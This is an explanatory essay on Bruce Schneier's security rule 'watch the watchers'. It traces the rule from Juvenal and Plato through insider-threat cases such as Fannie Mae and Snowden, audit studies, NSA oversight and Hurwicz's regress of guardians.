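# Bruce Schneier's rule "watch the watchers" and the oversight of those trusted to oversee

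## The rule and where it comes from

The security rule "watch the watchers" means that the people and procedures protecting a system need checking too, because they can fail like any other part of it. The question behind it, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), appears in a Roman satire written around AD 100, and people have since asked it about police forces, courts, spy agencies and auditors.

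Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who has written more than a dozen books, has argued for the rule since 2000. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research centre where he is a fellow, puts the readership of his newsletter and blog at over 250,000. He also lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and is an adjunct professor at the Munk School in Toronto.

### The wording of 2000

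The rule goes back at least to a magazine column, *The Process of Security* (2000), which Schneier closed with a checklist of twelve items. The last one reads: "Watch the Watchers. Audit your own processes. Regularly." He gave no example or reason, so readers have to infer its meaning from the rest of the column.

Schneier argues in the column that buying security products does not make a company secure. His evidence is that the same flaws keep coming back. Programmers had known since the 1960s about buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Yet in 1998 these flaws accounted for over two-thirds of the warnings from CERT, a body that publishes security alerts. If products will always have holes, he reasons, a company needs routines designed with those holes in mind. He compares these routines to double-entry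 bookkeeping. He also counts the company's own staff among the dangers, writing that insider attacks "will occur" and that someone has to detect them, repair the damage and prosecute.

Eight of the twelve items concern prevention, such as giving users no more privileges than their jobs require. The other four concern detection and response: look for attacks, respond to them, stay vigilant, and watch the watchers. It makes sense to put the last item in this group because detection depends so much on people. In Schneier's example, an attacker gets past a firewall and the intrusion detection software, but his attempts to seize an internal server leave traces in that server's log. The traces are useful only if somebody reads the log, and Schneier complains that companies too often ignore valuable alerts. Watching the watchers is a modest check on those readers. The item names the company's own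 processes rather than people, and it doesn't mention outside inspectors or government.

Chapter 24 of Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* (2000), his general book on digital security, reworks the same checklist and gives "Watch the Watchers" its own passage, in which the watchers are people. In a bank, managers audit the tellers and internal auditors audit the managers. Outside auditors then repeat the checks with different methods, in effect auditing the internal auditors. In a casino, dealers watch the players, floormen watch the dealers, pit bosses watch the floormen, and a surveillance team watches the pit bosses. Banks also force staff to take holidays so that a stand-in may discover whatever the absent employee was hiding. Schneier's example is Lloyd Benjamin Lewis, a bank operations officer who ran a large fraud for two years without taking a day off or coming in late.

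Schneier bases the rule more on human error than on crime: "people are people; they make mistakes." Even if a company has skilled administrators monitoring its systems around the clock, someone has to watch them, because every process has flaws and a second process has to catch them. He does describe crimes, including that of a man whose job was to check that slot machines were honest and who altered their chips so that they paid him jackpots. But in the same chapter he calls insiders allies for the most part, and he tells readers to trust no one, "especially yourself", so on his account checking a person doesn't imply an accusation.

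The passage is weakest on outside auditors. Schneier thinks they do not care whether they find problems, because they are paid either way. That holds for a single audit, but it is less obvious for an auditor who hopes the client will hire him again next year. Schneier also had a stake in the matter. He was chief technology officer of Counterpane, which sold network monitoring to other firms, and the chapter goes on to recommend that companies buy such services from outsiders.

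### Juvenal's guards

The Latin question comes from *Satire 6*, in which Juvenal spends nearly 700 lines warning a man called Postumus not to marry, mostly through lurid stories about unfaithful wives. At line 346 the speaker reports his old friends' advice: "Put on a lock and keep your wife indoors." In G. G. Ramsay's translation he answers, "who will ward the warders?", and explains that the wife plans ahead and begins with the guards.

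The reasoning behind the joke is sound. A husband who locks his wife in and posts guards at the door depends on the guards' loyalty instead of hers. They have the key and may have less reason than she does to care about his honour, and the wife now knows whom she needs to win over. About a hundred lines earlier, Juvenal has a mother-in-law slip past the husband's guards or bribe them on her daughter's behalf. Schneier's *Basketball Referees and Single Points of Failure* (2007) describes the computer version, in which hackers who have broken into a system routinely try to erase the logs that would expose them.

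In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, announced in *A Bodleian MS. of Juvenal* that he had found a longer version of the passage. It was in a manuscript from the late eleventh or early twelfth century that contained thirty-four previously unknown lines of the poem. The new lines attack the effeminate men whom a husband admits to his house because he thinks they are harmless. The speaker warns that the effeminacy may be an act and that such a man may prove the most vigorous of lovers. The lines then repeat the friends' advice about the lock and the question about the guards. They add that these guards keep quiet about the girl's affairs "at this price" (*hac mercede*), and that everyone hushes up a crime in which all have a share. The Latin does not specify the price, but in a common translation it is the girl herself.

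The addition changes how the guarding fails. In the short version, the wife gets to the guards first, and the reader has to imagine how. In the Oxford version, the guards have taken payment and become her accomplices. They can't expose her without exposing themselves, so a husband who questions them will learn nothing.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Juvenal wrote the Oxford lines. Sosin (2000), in *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment*, reports that the poet and Latinist A. E. Housman defended them, as did Edward Courtney in his commentary on the satires. Franz Bücheler rejected them in the year of their discovery, and J. A. Willis left them out of the accepted text in his 1997 edition. Sosin argues that Ausonius, a fourth-century poet of Bordeaux, knew the lines. In a short poem in memory of his sister, Ausonius uses the phrase *seria vitam*, which almost matches *seria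 vitae* in the Oxford lines and stands at the same place in the verse. The match would be thin evidence by itself, but Sosin adds that no earlier surviving writer pairs the two words, and that Ausonius responds to the Oxford passage at several other points, contrasting his chaste sister with its scheming wife. If Sosin is right, the lines are at least seven centuries older than the manuscript, though they could still be a forgery from before Ausonius's time.

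The authenticity of the familiar three lines is also uncertain. They overlap with the end of the Oxford passage, and many modern editors regard them as a later insertion. The most quoted line in Juvenal may therefore not be his in the form people quote. In both versions, the setting is a bedroom and the watchers are household guards, and people only later used the line against governments.

### Plato's guardians

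People sometimes credit the line to Plato, who wrote nothing quite like it. A passage in his *Republic*, written nearly five centuries before Juvenal, comes close to denying that the problem exists. In the dialogue, Socrates designs an ideal city protected by a class of guardians, from whom the rulers are drawn. When he remarks that a guardian is the last person who should be allowed to get drunk, his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for "a guardian" to "need a guard". Glaucon is talking about drinking, though his reply sounds like a theory of government out of context.

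Plato's real answer, in the pages that follow, is mostly about how to produce guardians who deserve the city's trust. Education comes first. Then the older generation observes the young from childhood and tests whether they keep the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. Socrates says a person can be argued out of this conviction, forget it over time, or abandon it because of pain, pleasure or fear. The tests imitate each of these, and only those who pass them all may rule.

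Socrates also proposes what he calls a noble lie. He wants the citizens to believe that they were all born from the earth, and so are siblings, and that the god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into farmers and craftsmen. He would like even the rulers to believe it. Glaucon doubts that the first generation could, but thinks their descendants might. A guardian who believes the story has a reason to look after the city even when no one is watching him.

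Plato backs up the guardians' education with rules about property. He has Socrates compare bad guardians to sheepdogs that attack the flock, and when Glaucon insists that theirs have surely had a good education, Socrates declines to vouch for it. The guardians may own nothing beyond necessities, may not touch gold or silver, and receive just enough food to last the year. None of them may have a house or storeroom that is closed to anyone who wants to walk in. That last rule allows a kind of inspection, and the ban on wealth removes a temptation. Plato also recognizes that a false guardian can ruin the city, whereas a cobbler who only pretends to be a cobbler does it little harm.

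In these pages, no separate body has the job of checking the rulers. Plato focuses almost entirely on the character of the people he trusts, before he gives them power. Schneier's rule is for people who already have power and whose character nobody can be sure of.

### The Latin line against state surveillance

Six years after the checklist, Schneier used the Latin proverb for a different purpose, to defend privacy. In *The Eternal Value of Privacy* (2006), an essay for *Wired*, he responds to people who defend cameras, identity checks and data mining with the question of what an innocent person has to hide. He objects that the question treats privacy as a way to hide wrongdoing, when it is a human right and a condition of dignity. He thinks two proverbs make the case best. One is "Absolute power corrupts absolutely." The other is *Quis custodiet custodes ipsos?*, which he translates as "Who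 watches the watchers?" and gives in a slightly different word order from Juvenal's.

Schneier argues that anyone who watches a person for long enough will find something to arrest or blackmail him with. He cites the boast attributed to Cardinal Richelieu that six lines written by the most honest man would be enough to hang him. Without privacy, Schneier argues, officials will misuse the information they collect to peep, to sell to marketers or to spy on political enemies, and they can do this to people who have done nothing wrong.

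In 2000, the watchers Schneier had in mind were a company's security staff, and his remedy was more watching. In the 2006 essay, the state is watching its citizens, and he wants the surveillance agencies to leave people alone. He does not propose an inspector for them. He combined the two ideas later, in *Audit* (2008), where he accepts that the police need intrusive powers and argues that warrants keep those powers in check. His example is the US National Security Agency's eavesdropping without warrants. He writes that the government already had the authority to listen to foreign terrorists, but wanted to avoid going before a secret court, even after the fact.

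### The broad principle and its terms

One can combine these pieces into a principle broader than the checklist item. Everyone a system trusts, including those who guard, inspect or audit it, should be subject to checks that let someone else establish what they did and hold them to account, even where betrayal seems unlikely.

Schneier never wrote that sentence, which combines ideas from several of his works. The idea of checking the guards' own procedures comes from his 2000 column, and the chain of people who check one another comes from *Secrets and Lies*. The clause about unlikely betrayal comes from his 2007 essay on Tim Donaghy, a basketball referee who had confessed to gambling and selling inside information, and whom investigators suspected of fixing games. A referee's job is to keep others honest, and Schneier puts a corrupt one in the same class as a corrupt judge, police officer,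 customs inspector or food-safety inspector. He argues that monitoring is justified where one such person can do great damage, even if corruption is unlikely, and that a high chance of detection and severe penalties will deter most of those tempted. The basketball league claimed to monitor its referees for suspicious patterns, but nobody had explained why it missed Donaghy. The rule's extension to police and spy agencies comes from Schneier's essay on audit.

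The rule depends on the difference between *trusted* and *trustworthy*, which ordinary speech blurs. A trusted person is someone a system relies on and gives access or authority to, whether or not they deserve it. A trustworthy person is someone who will not betray that trust. A shop owner, for example, trusts every cashier from the moment she hands over the till, because somebody has to handle the money. She cannot see whether a particular cashier is trustworthy, and his manners and references are poor evidence of it.

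Schneier uses the cash register to explain *audit*, which he defines as "figuring out who did what after the fact". The register records each transaction, and at closing time the owner compares the total with the money in the drawer. She does not need to decide beforehand which cashiers are honest. If money is missing, she still has to find out whether the cause was theft or bad arithmetic. The audit also depends on the quality of the record, since a sale that the cashier never rang up will not appear in the total.

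An *insider* is a trusted person with legitimate access, seen as a possible source of harm. The contract workers at the US State Department who looked through Barack Obama's passport file in 2008 were insiders, because their jobs gave them access to the system. An *overseer* is a person or body charged with checking others, such as an auditor, court, inspector or regulator. Overseers need access and authority to do their work, so they are trusted people too. The principle therefore applies to them and to whoever checks them, with no obvious place to stop.

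## Trusted insiders and how Schneier would limit them

An auditor who can open a company's books poses the same basic problem as a clerk or system administrator who can open its files. Schneier set out his general methods for dealing with such people in *Insiders* (2009), an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*'s website. The essay is about a contractor who nearly destroyed the data of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage finance company.

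### The Fannie Mae logic bomb

Rajendrasinh Makwana worked on Fannie Mae's servers from 2006 until October 24, 2008, when the company fired him. The same day he planted a logic bomb, hidden code that he set to run on January 31, 2009. It would have locked administrators out, disabled the software that monitored the network, wiped the data and spread to all 4,000 servers. Schneier thought it would have closed Fannie Mae for at least a week, and that the court papers' damage estimate of millions of dollars was too low.

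Another programmer found the code within days, which Schneier attributes to pure luck. According to the Justice Department's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), the discovery came on October 29, and the code was inside a routine program. Investigators traced it to Makwana through computer logs and his laptop. A jury convicted him in October 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and three years of supervised release.

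Fannie Mae had given Makwana access to its network and paid him while he learned how it worked, whereas an outsider would have had to break in and then learn it. Firewalls and passwords could not keep him out, because his job required access. Insiders may also have strong motives, and Schneier expected the recession's layoffs to strengthen them.

Schneier argues that replacing trusted people with machines only moves the trust to the people who design, program, install and maintain the machines. A county that stops counting ballots by hand no longer has to trust its counters, but it must trust programmers its officials may never meet. Machines can also let one insider do more damage. A dishonest teller can empty one drawer, whereas Makwana's code could have reached every server the company had.

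### Five techniques

Schneier lists five ways to deal with trusted people, all much older than computers. One is to have fewer of them. If only two people know the combination to a safe, only those two can misuse it. Schneier assumes that Fannie Mae already restricted who could put scripts on its servers. Somebody still had to run those servers, and a smaller team might well have included Makwana.

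Another is screening, which is meant to ensure that trusted people are also trustworthy. It includes background checks, lie-detector tests and bonding, in which a third party with enough money agrees to cover losses if an employee is dishonest. Schneier thinks Fannie Mae probably screened its staff. But if Makwana acted out of revenge for his dismissal, his motive did not exist when he was hired, so checks at that point could not have found it.

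Screening would have helped more in a recent case. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026) reports that the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into a government computer. They later worked for a company that served more than 45 federal agencies. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction in February 2025, it fired both brothers in an online meeting. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information.

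*Compartmentalization* means giving each person only the access the job needs, so that one betrayal does limited damage. Schneier's *Protecting Against Leakers* (2013) gives the example of a cash machine, which the armoured-car crew can open but the bank's president cannot. At Fannie Mae, barriers between groups of servers might have confined the bomb to one group. But they would have been hard to apply to Makwana, since system administrators often need wide access.

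Schneier also recommends overlapping spheres of trust, so that one person checks another's work. In a cinema, one employee sells the ticket and a second tears it, which makes it harder for either to cheat the owner. The strictest form is *two-person control*, which requires two people to act together to carry out a sensitive action, such as using two keys to launch a nuclear missile. This was Fannie Mae's best chance of stopping the bomb, because a second engineer who had to approve every change could have refused this one if he had read the code closely enough to see what it did. Schneier says the company obviously had no process for checking one person's changes to the servers, and he is sure that such a process would have cost too much.

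The remaining technique is to detect betrayals afterwards and prosecute. It worked against Makwana only because someone had already found the code. If the code had run, his prison sentence would not have restored the data. The evidence might have been lost too, since Raw Story (2010) reports that the script would also have erased log files.

Schneier's practical advice is simpler than any of these measures. He says Fannie Mae should have cut off Makwana's access as soon as it fired him, not at the end of the day. That would have worked if Makwana wrote the bomb after he was fired, but one reader of the essay doubted that anyone could have written it in a few hours. An employee who expects to be fired can plant the code beforehand, and then only a check by someone else is likely to catch it.

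### What the logs showed about Obama's records

Some jobs leave little room for preventing the misuse of access. A nurse may need a patient's file within seconds, so a hospital cannot make her wait for a second signature. In a 2008 essay, Schneier argues that audit is the main protection in such places, and illustrates this with three breaches of Barack Obama's privacy that year.

Schneier ranks the three organizations by how well they could identify the culprits. The State Department did best, because supervisors learned from an alarm that someone had opened Obama's passport file and who had done it. The phone company Verizon had narrowed its search to a few employees who might have looked at his phone records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose employee had leaked the immigration status of Obama's aunt, still had no idea who was responsible.

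Other records of the passport case make the State Department look less impressive. The department's *On-the-Record Briefing on Unauthorized Accessed Passport Records* (2008) confirms that the alarm caught three contract workers, in January, February and March. Two lost their jobs and the third received a lesser punishment. But their supervisors did not tell the department's leaders, who learned of the breaches only after a reporter emailed the spokesman. Harold Geisel (2008), the acting inspector general, told a Senate hearing on *Controls and Notification for Access to Passport Records* that the department had no rules at the time for reporting such incidents.

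The alarm also covered only prominent people, and it was unclear how well it protected even them. In testimony to the same hearing, Mark Duda (2008), who led the inspector general's review, said that about 20,500 people had active accounts on the passport system. His team picked 150 well-known names and found that users had opened the files of 127 of them a total of 4,148 times over five and a half years. He could not say how many of those visits were improper. Nextgov's *Panel chastises State Department on passport breaches* (2008) explains that the system could show that someone had opened a file but not whether the reason was legitimate. Users of the tax authorities' database, by contrast, had to enter a reason.

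Verizon had the same difficulty. In a statement carried by ABC7 News, its chief executive said the company had put everyone who had opened Obama's account, "whether authorized or not", on paid leave while it worked out who had a good reason. Verizon later fired the snoopers, according to Scientific American's *Obama cell phone snoopers canned*.

The immigration agency eventually found its leaker after an investigation of nearly two years, the Las Vegas Sun (2013) reported. Investigators asked an official about calls to a reporter from his government phone, and he at first claimed they were social. Even a perfect log of the agency's database might not have identified him, because a log records who opened a file, not who heard about its contents in a meeting. HuffPost's *ICE Official Who Leaked Obama's Aunt's Immigration Status* reports that another employee had looked into the aunt's case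 and the news had then spread up the chain of command. The leaker said he had refused to run a search for the reporter.

### Referees, spies and missing logs

Organizations cannot watch everyone equally closely, so they must decide whom to watch first. In his referee essay, Schneier looks for places where an insider can make a small change that has a large effect. He uses basketball as his example because a team has only five players on court, so one star can carry it. A referee who wants that team to lose can call a few early fouls on the star, forcing the coach to rest him. Players make contact on nearly every play and referees ignore most of it, so a crooked call looks much like an honest one. Schneier calls the referees "single points of catastrophic failure." There were only three of them, with no formal replay and no second opinion.

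Even a complete record may reveal little. Donaghy, the referee in the essay, worked in front of a crowd, but a record of the fouls he called, like the passport log, showed only what he did and not why.

Readers of Schneier's essay on audit objected that an audit comes too late to prevent anything. His answer was deterrence, which does not work on people who accept the punishment, such as the spies and suicide bombers the readers mentioned. Schneier had already conceded something close to this two weeks after the referee essay, when he wrote about a Pakistani army officer who had blown himself up in his unit's mess, killing 19 other officers. He thought there was probably no practical way to prevent such attacks by trusted insiders.

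System administrators often maintain the machines that record their own actions, so a company that relies on audit has to keep its logs where its administrators cannot alter them. Even with an intact log, investigators can suspect the wrong person. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor in Ohio, attacked his former employer's network through another employee's account, causing more than $860,000 in losses. According to the Justice Department's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*, his use of that account led to an investigation of the other employee.

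### Testing the cash register

Schneier cites the cash register as everyday proof that auditing keeps people honest. Pierce, Snow and McAfee tested a similar claim in *Cleaning House* (2013), a study of 392 restaurants in five American chains. The restaurants' tills already recorded every sale. Between 2010 and 2012, each restaurant added Restaurant Guard, a program that searched those records for signs of theft and sent managers a weekly report naming the suspects.

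Servers knew how to steal from a till without leaving the cash short of the recorded total. In the "wagon wheel", a customer pays cash for a drink, and the server then moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The server keeps the price of one drink. The till shows one drink sold instead of two, so the cash matches the total at closing time, and only someone who looks at the pattern of transfers will notice the theft.

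The chains' restaurants received the program at different times, based on the schedule of the vendor's installers rather than the amount of theft at each restaurant. The researchers could therefore compare the change at restaurants that had just received it with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting. The vendor also ran the program on older records, so the researchers could measure theft that managers could not see at the time.

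Theft that the program could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and drink sales rose by about 10.5%. Managers seldom fired the servers named in the reports, partly because training replacements was expensive. Almost all the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour.

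This is good evidence for Schneier's view that audit deters, although servers had stolen even while the tills kept records. They stole less once they had reason to think someone was examining those records. The result also suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than a harsh penalty, as one reader of *Insiders* had argued.

The revenue figure is harder to interpret because it is more than a hundred times the measured fall in theft. The program flagged only cases too blatant for a server to explain away, so some of the gain may be hidden theft that stopped. Pierce and colleagues think servers also worked harder for tips to replace the money they had been stealing. The restaurants began receiving productivity rankings of their servers at the same time, which could have had a similar effect, but bartenders, who were not ranked, improved as well. The researchers could not see whether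 anyone had switched to stealing food or stock. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), the version published in *Management Science*, kept the main result and considered other explanations for the gain, including a greater sense of fairness among staff.

### What the controls cost

In 2013 Schneier put the cost of qualifying one person for a top-secret clearance at about $4,000. He wrote that two-person control can double personnel costs. If an administrator earns $100,000, a full-time partner on the same salary adds another $100,000 every year. That helps explain why he thought Fannie Mae could not afford to have someone check every change. Compartmentalization costs less but slows people down, especially where their tasks keep changing and they need new permissions each time.

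Readers of *Insiders* had complained that the list left out the obvious measure of paying trusted people well and giving them reasons to stay loyal. After another reader made the same point about his 2013 essay, Schneier added a note saying that better-paid people are less likely to betray an employer and that he should have included this.

### Snowden

Schneier wrote that essay about Edward Snowden, a system administrator who had left a National Security Agency facility in May 2013 with copies of thousands of classified documents. The agency's background investigations had not kept him out, and neither had its lie-detector tests, which Schneier says don't work. Compartmentalization failed because his job gave him access to everything on many of the agency's machines, including documents he had no need to read. Schneier thinks two-person control, with a notice to Snowden's superior each time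 he downloaded a file, would have exposed him well before he flew to Hong Kong. That may be optimistic, because an administrator handles files all day and a superior who receives hundreds of notices may stop reading them.

The agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced two-person control for administrators of highly classified computers and planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%. A Defense Department audit in 2016 found the reforms incomplete. Government Executive (2017) reports that the agency had carried out four of seven key steps, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. It had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. According to the audit report, released through the National Security Archive, staff did not consistently secure the server racks. Schneier, in *NSA Insider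 Security Post-Snowden* (2017), concluded that the agency's efforts weren't "going very well."

Yet Schneier was glad that Snowden had succeeded. Schneier wrote that he had "blown a whistle that long needed blowing", and elsewhere urged people with classified knowledge of the agency's surveillance to expose it, adding that ["We need whistleblowers."]

The two positions are hard to combine, because the controls that would have stopped Makwana would also have stopped Snowden. A second administrator can see that a colleague is copying files he does not need, but cannot judge whether the public ought to read them, and may not want to if he works for the same agency.

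Schneier offers no control that distinguishes saboteurs from whistle-blowers. Instead, he says an organization's best defence is not to do things it would hate to see on the front page of a newspaper. One reader called this naive, since honest organizations also have secrets, such as unreleased products or the names of an intelligence service's sources. The advice also does nothing about an insider with a grudge. In October 2013 Schneier gave a less absolute version, writing that the agency should assume all its operations will become public and weigh the consequences beforehand. Under that version, an agency may still keep secrets, but it has to ask whether each operation would be worthwhile if an insider revealed it.

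## Who oversees the overseers

An agency that asks how its operations would look on a front page is still judging its own conduct. Schneier's rule calls for someone else to check that judgment. Every system relies on trusted people, and any of them may make a mistake or betray that trust. Overseers are trusted people too, so they also need oversight.

Schneier says outright that systems depend on trusted people and that such people may fail. In his essay on audit, he notes that thousands of people need legitimate access to a large database and that some will be tempted to abuse it. He gives examples of overseers who are trusted people, such as the bank's internal auditors, the referee and the corrupt food inspector, but he doesn't say that overseers in general are trusted people. That premise is an inference from his examples, and so is the conclusion that every overseer needs oversight.

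The argument also has a gap, because showing that someone may fail does not show that checking them is worthwhile. Schneier's referee essay adds the missing condition that the person could do great damage. With that condition, the argument clearly covers judges, spy agencies and the auditors of large companies, but it may not cover an inspector whose worst mistake would do little harm.

### Separation of powers as a security system

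Schneier applied the idea to a whole government after a debate at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the national security site Lawfare, had argued that Congress should have essentially no say when Barack Obama wants to know what Vladimir Putin is talking about. Edward Snowden, who joined remotely, replied that any court outside Russia would sign a warrant for that surveillance.

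Setting the legal question aside, Schneier (2015) argues in *Accountability as a Security System* that a country should let individuals carry out as few secret, unaccountable acts on its behalf as possible. Though neither a lawyer nor a political scientist, he writes that to him the checks and balances in the US constitution "are a security system." They limit what any person or group can do alone and make institutions approve one another's actions. Courts issue warrants to the police, independent auditors verify company accounts, and all three branches of government have a say in the law. This resembles two-person control on the scale of a state, though Schneier does not make the comparison in the essay.

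He concedes that the principle "quickly falls apart" because nobody can run a modern country if every action needs review and approval. Congress therefore passes broad laws and leaves the detail to agencies, police officers use their discretion, and people vote only every two, four or six years. But he thinks these compromises reflect the slow travel and communications of the eighteenth century. In his view, a court could now approve far more, including surveillance of Putin, and the FBI already has procedures for acting before getting approval in an emergency. He admits that nobody will know whether this can work for foreign surveillance until someone tries it. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone has to decide which actions may escape review, and that this decision needs review as well.

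Wittes (2015), in *A Response to Bruce Schneier and a Cautious Defense of Energy in the Executive*, answered with the example of a power more frightening than surveillance, the president's power to order a nuclear strike on Moscow without asking a court or Congress. Wittes finds this power terrifying, but he would be more afraid of a president who lacked it. He follows Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1788 that one person can act with a speed and secrecy that a group cannot, and that this advantage is lost if others must consent.

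Wittes also argues that more oversight can reduce accountability, because "when everyone's responsible, then nobody is." If a court has to approve each operation, a president can blame the court for refusing a warrant, or for being so strict that nobody bothered to apply. This objection is stronger for public decisions than for secret ones. A president who acts alone and in secret is solely responsible, but voters cannot hold him accountable if they never learn what he did.

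His practical objection is harder to answer. Judges who reviewed all foreign spying would need a much larger staff, and Wittes thinks they would in effect become part of the intelligence community. They might then lose the independence from the agencies that makes their approval worth having. He does accept, though, that Congress could sensibly legislate on some of the surveillance that presidents now regulate by executive order.

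### Good rules and obedience to rules

A court that approves surveillance can check whether an agency obeys its rules, but the rules themselves may be bad. In his book *Data and Goliath* (2015), Schneier therefore distinguishes two levels of oversight. *Strategic oversight* means checking whether the rules are the right ones. *Tactical oversight* means checking whether people follow them, using tools such as audits, approvals and disciplinary procedures. He quoted the passage in *The NSA and "Intelligence Legalism"* (2016). He writes that the National Security Agency can do much of the tactical oversight itself, by training its analysts and auditing its systems, but that it "should not get to decide what rules it should follow."

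Schneier counts the warrant as a form of audit. Police normally need a warrant before a search, whereas an audit comes afterward, but the application leaves a record. The officer has to tell a judge whom he wants to search and why, so anyone who questions the search later can compare what he did with what he requested. The warrant is tactical oversight, because the judge decides whether the application meets the legal standard and seldom has reason to ask whether the standard is wise.

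Law professor Margo Schlanger argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) that the NSA and its overseers ask "Can we (legally) do X?" and not "Should we do X?" In a preview of the article for Just Security, she reports that hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies spend most of their working days on compliance and oversight. Of the more than a dozen offices that did this work, only the two newest and smallest helped to shape policy.

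Schlanger offers several reasons. Compliance takes so much work that it leaves little time for anything else. The law also protects privacy only weakly, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires the NSA to limit intrusions on Americans only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. Once a court has approved a program, officials can cite the approval as proof that the program is a good idea. When a federal privacy board declined to call one large program illegal, its report had little effect, as though legality had been the only question. In *Infiltrate the NSA*, Schlanger proposes, among other remedies, more insiders who care about civil liberties and have the power to act on that concern.

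Her criticism assumes that the agency largely obeys its rules. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer, replied in Just Security that the NSA had broken the rules since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had used legal language to justify what it wanted to do anyway. If Granick is right, tactical oversight failed too, and better rules would not have been enough.

A misread term shows how difficult even tactical oversight can be. *Understanding Footnote 14* (DeLong and Hennessey, 2016) describes an NSA program that collected business records under an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance cases in secret. The NSA misread the term "archived data" in the order and built part of the program on that reading. Its reports to the court then misdescribed the program, so the judges could not see the mistake until the government disclosed it in 2009.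 The lawyers relied on the technical staff to spot errors, and the technical staff relied on the lawyers to know which details mattered, so each group had reason to think the other was checking.

DeLong and Hennessey, both former NSA lawyers, think such problems are hard to avoid. They imagine an order to delete all data after two years. Engineers would have to ask whether "deleted" means hidden from analysts or wiped from the disk, whether backups count, and when the two years begin. Lawyers would then have to decide which of these questions to take to the Justice Department or the court.

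In *Intelligence Oversight and How It Can Fail* (2016), Schneier says he would have read "archived" as the NSA did. He believes the agency tries hard to follow its rules but interprets ambiguities aggressively and benefits from its friendly relations with its overseers. One of his readers argued that honest misreadings should reduce surveillance about as often as they increase it, but had never heard of the NSA doing less spying than the law allowed. This is a good test in principle, but cases in which an agency collects too little are unlikely to make the news.

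Violations continued in other programs. An article in Lawfare describes how the court approved a 2019 renewal of surveillance under Section 702, a law aimed at foreigners abroad, while revealing further breaches of the rules. Critics asked what it would take for the court to refuse. The article argues that the court was doing its job, but even if that is true, it may not answer the critics' question.

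### The regress

The main objection to Schneier's rule is that it never ends. If a court needs to watch the NSA because the NSA may fail, someone needs to watch the court, and someone else needs to watch that person. This is the *regress of overseers*. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discusses it in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, and remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." He received the prize for his work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result.

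Hurwicz distinguishes a guard's legal strategies, such as reporting a thief, from illegal ones, such as accepting a bribe from the thief. Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy, and some call such an outcome self-enforcing. Hurwicz disagrees because the usual analysis considers only legal strategies, and a guard who would gain nothing from any lawful change may still gain from a bribe. In the strictest sense, enforcement works when every illegal strategy is worse for a player than some legal one. Hurwicz thinks this standard demands too much, since a person who would normally obey the law may lose by doing so when everyone else is breaking it.

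Guards can exploit this weakness by colluding. Suppose a guard can take a bribe of $1,000 and would lose $10,000 if caught. If he cares only about money, he should refuse if the chance of being caught is above one in ten. But if he pays the guard above him $400 to keep quiet, the risk falls almost to zero and he keeps $600. Hurwicz describes an agency where staff took bribes and paid a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors.

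One way to avoid an endless chain of guards is to have them watch one another in a circle. In Hurwicz's version, guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so three guards are enough to leave nobody unwatched. However, Hurwicz says the circle works only if watching makes people honest, which is the point in dispute. The three guards could divide the treasure among themselves, and each would have a reason to protect the others, like the bribed guards in the Oxford lines of Juvenal.

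The chain of overseers can also end with someone who won't take the bribe. Hurwicz calls these people *intervenors*, who are guardians that reject corruption on ethical grounds and have enough power or standing to restrain those below them. He thinks they exist but are rare, and says Plato's Glaucon assumed all guardians were like this. An honest judge at the top can end the chain, but only if the people below him can't hide the evidence and the people who appoint judges can recognize an honest one.

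Hurwicz does not think society has to depend on intervenors. If the supervisors of corrupt officials hold elected office, voters can remove them, which gives them a selfish reason to keep their staff honest. The voters become the top-level guardians, though they are also among the people the lowest guardians protect. This answer requires free elections and, in Hurwicz's phrase, "an aroused public," but officials who collude can hide their corruption from the public. A majority may also benefit from an abuse, or not want a law enforced. Hurwicz's example of a rule that failed is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

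Senior judicial officials eventually ended the bribery in the unnamed agency Hurwicz describes by setting up a sting and having the corrupt staff arrested. They acted out of self-interest. Although they were not elected, they had more to gain from exposing the scheme than from joining it, because the case helped their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz concludes from such cases only that enforcement is possible in some societies and for some rules.

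An auditor who read Schneier's essay on audit wrote that nobody can rule out collusion, so the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. On that view, the chain of overseers can stop early. If each overseer misses one offence in ten, and their failures are independent, two overseers miss one in a hundred and three miss one in a thousand. But overseers who collude miss the same offences, so a third adds almost nothing. An organization may therefore gain more from one overseer with different loyalties than from several who share an employer. Another reader cited a military base whose security auditors report to a separate chain of command.

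### Publicity and unequal power

Schneier's answer to the NSA's failures is "more public scrutiny." Publicity adds more possible overseers than any agency could bribe. But the public sees only what someone releases, and officials who want to protect one another can withhold any record they control, much as supervisors at the State Department kept the passport alarms to themselves. A reader of Schneier's 2016 post added that the public would have to rely on summaries of secret programs, which officials would probably write less carefully than they wrote their mistaken reports to the court. The reader proposed paying NSA engineers a bounty for each inaccuracy they found.

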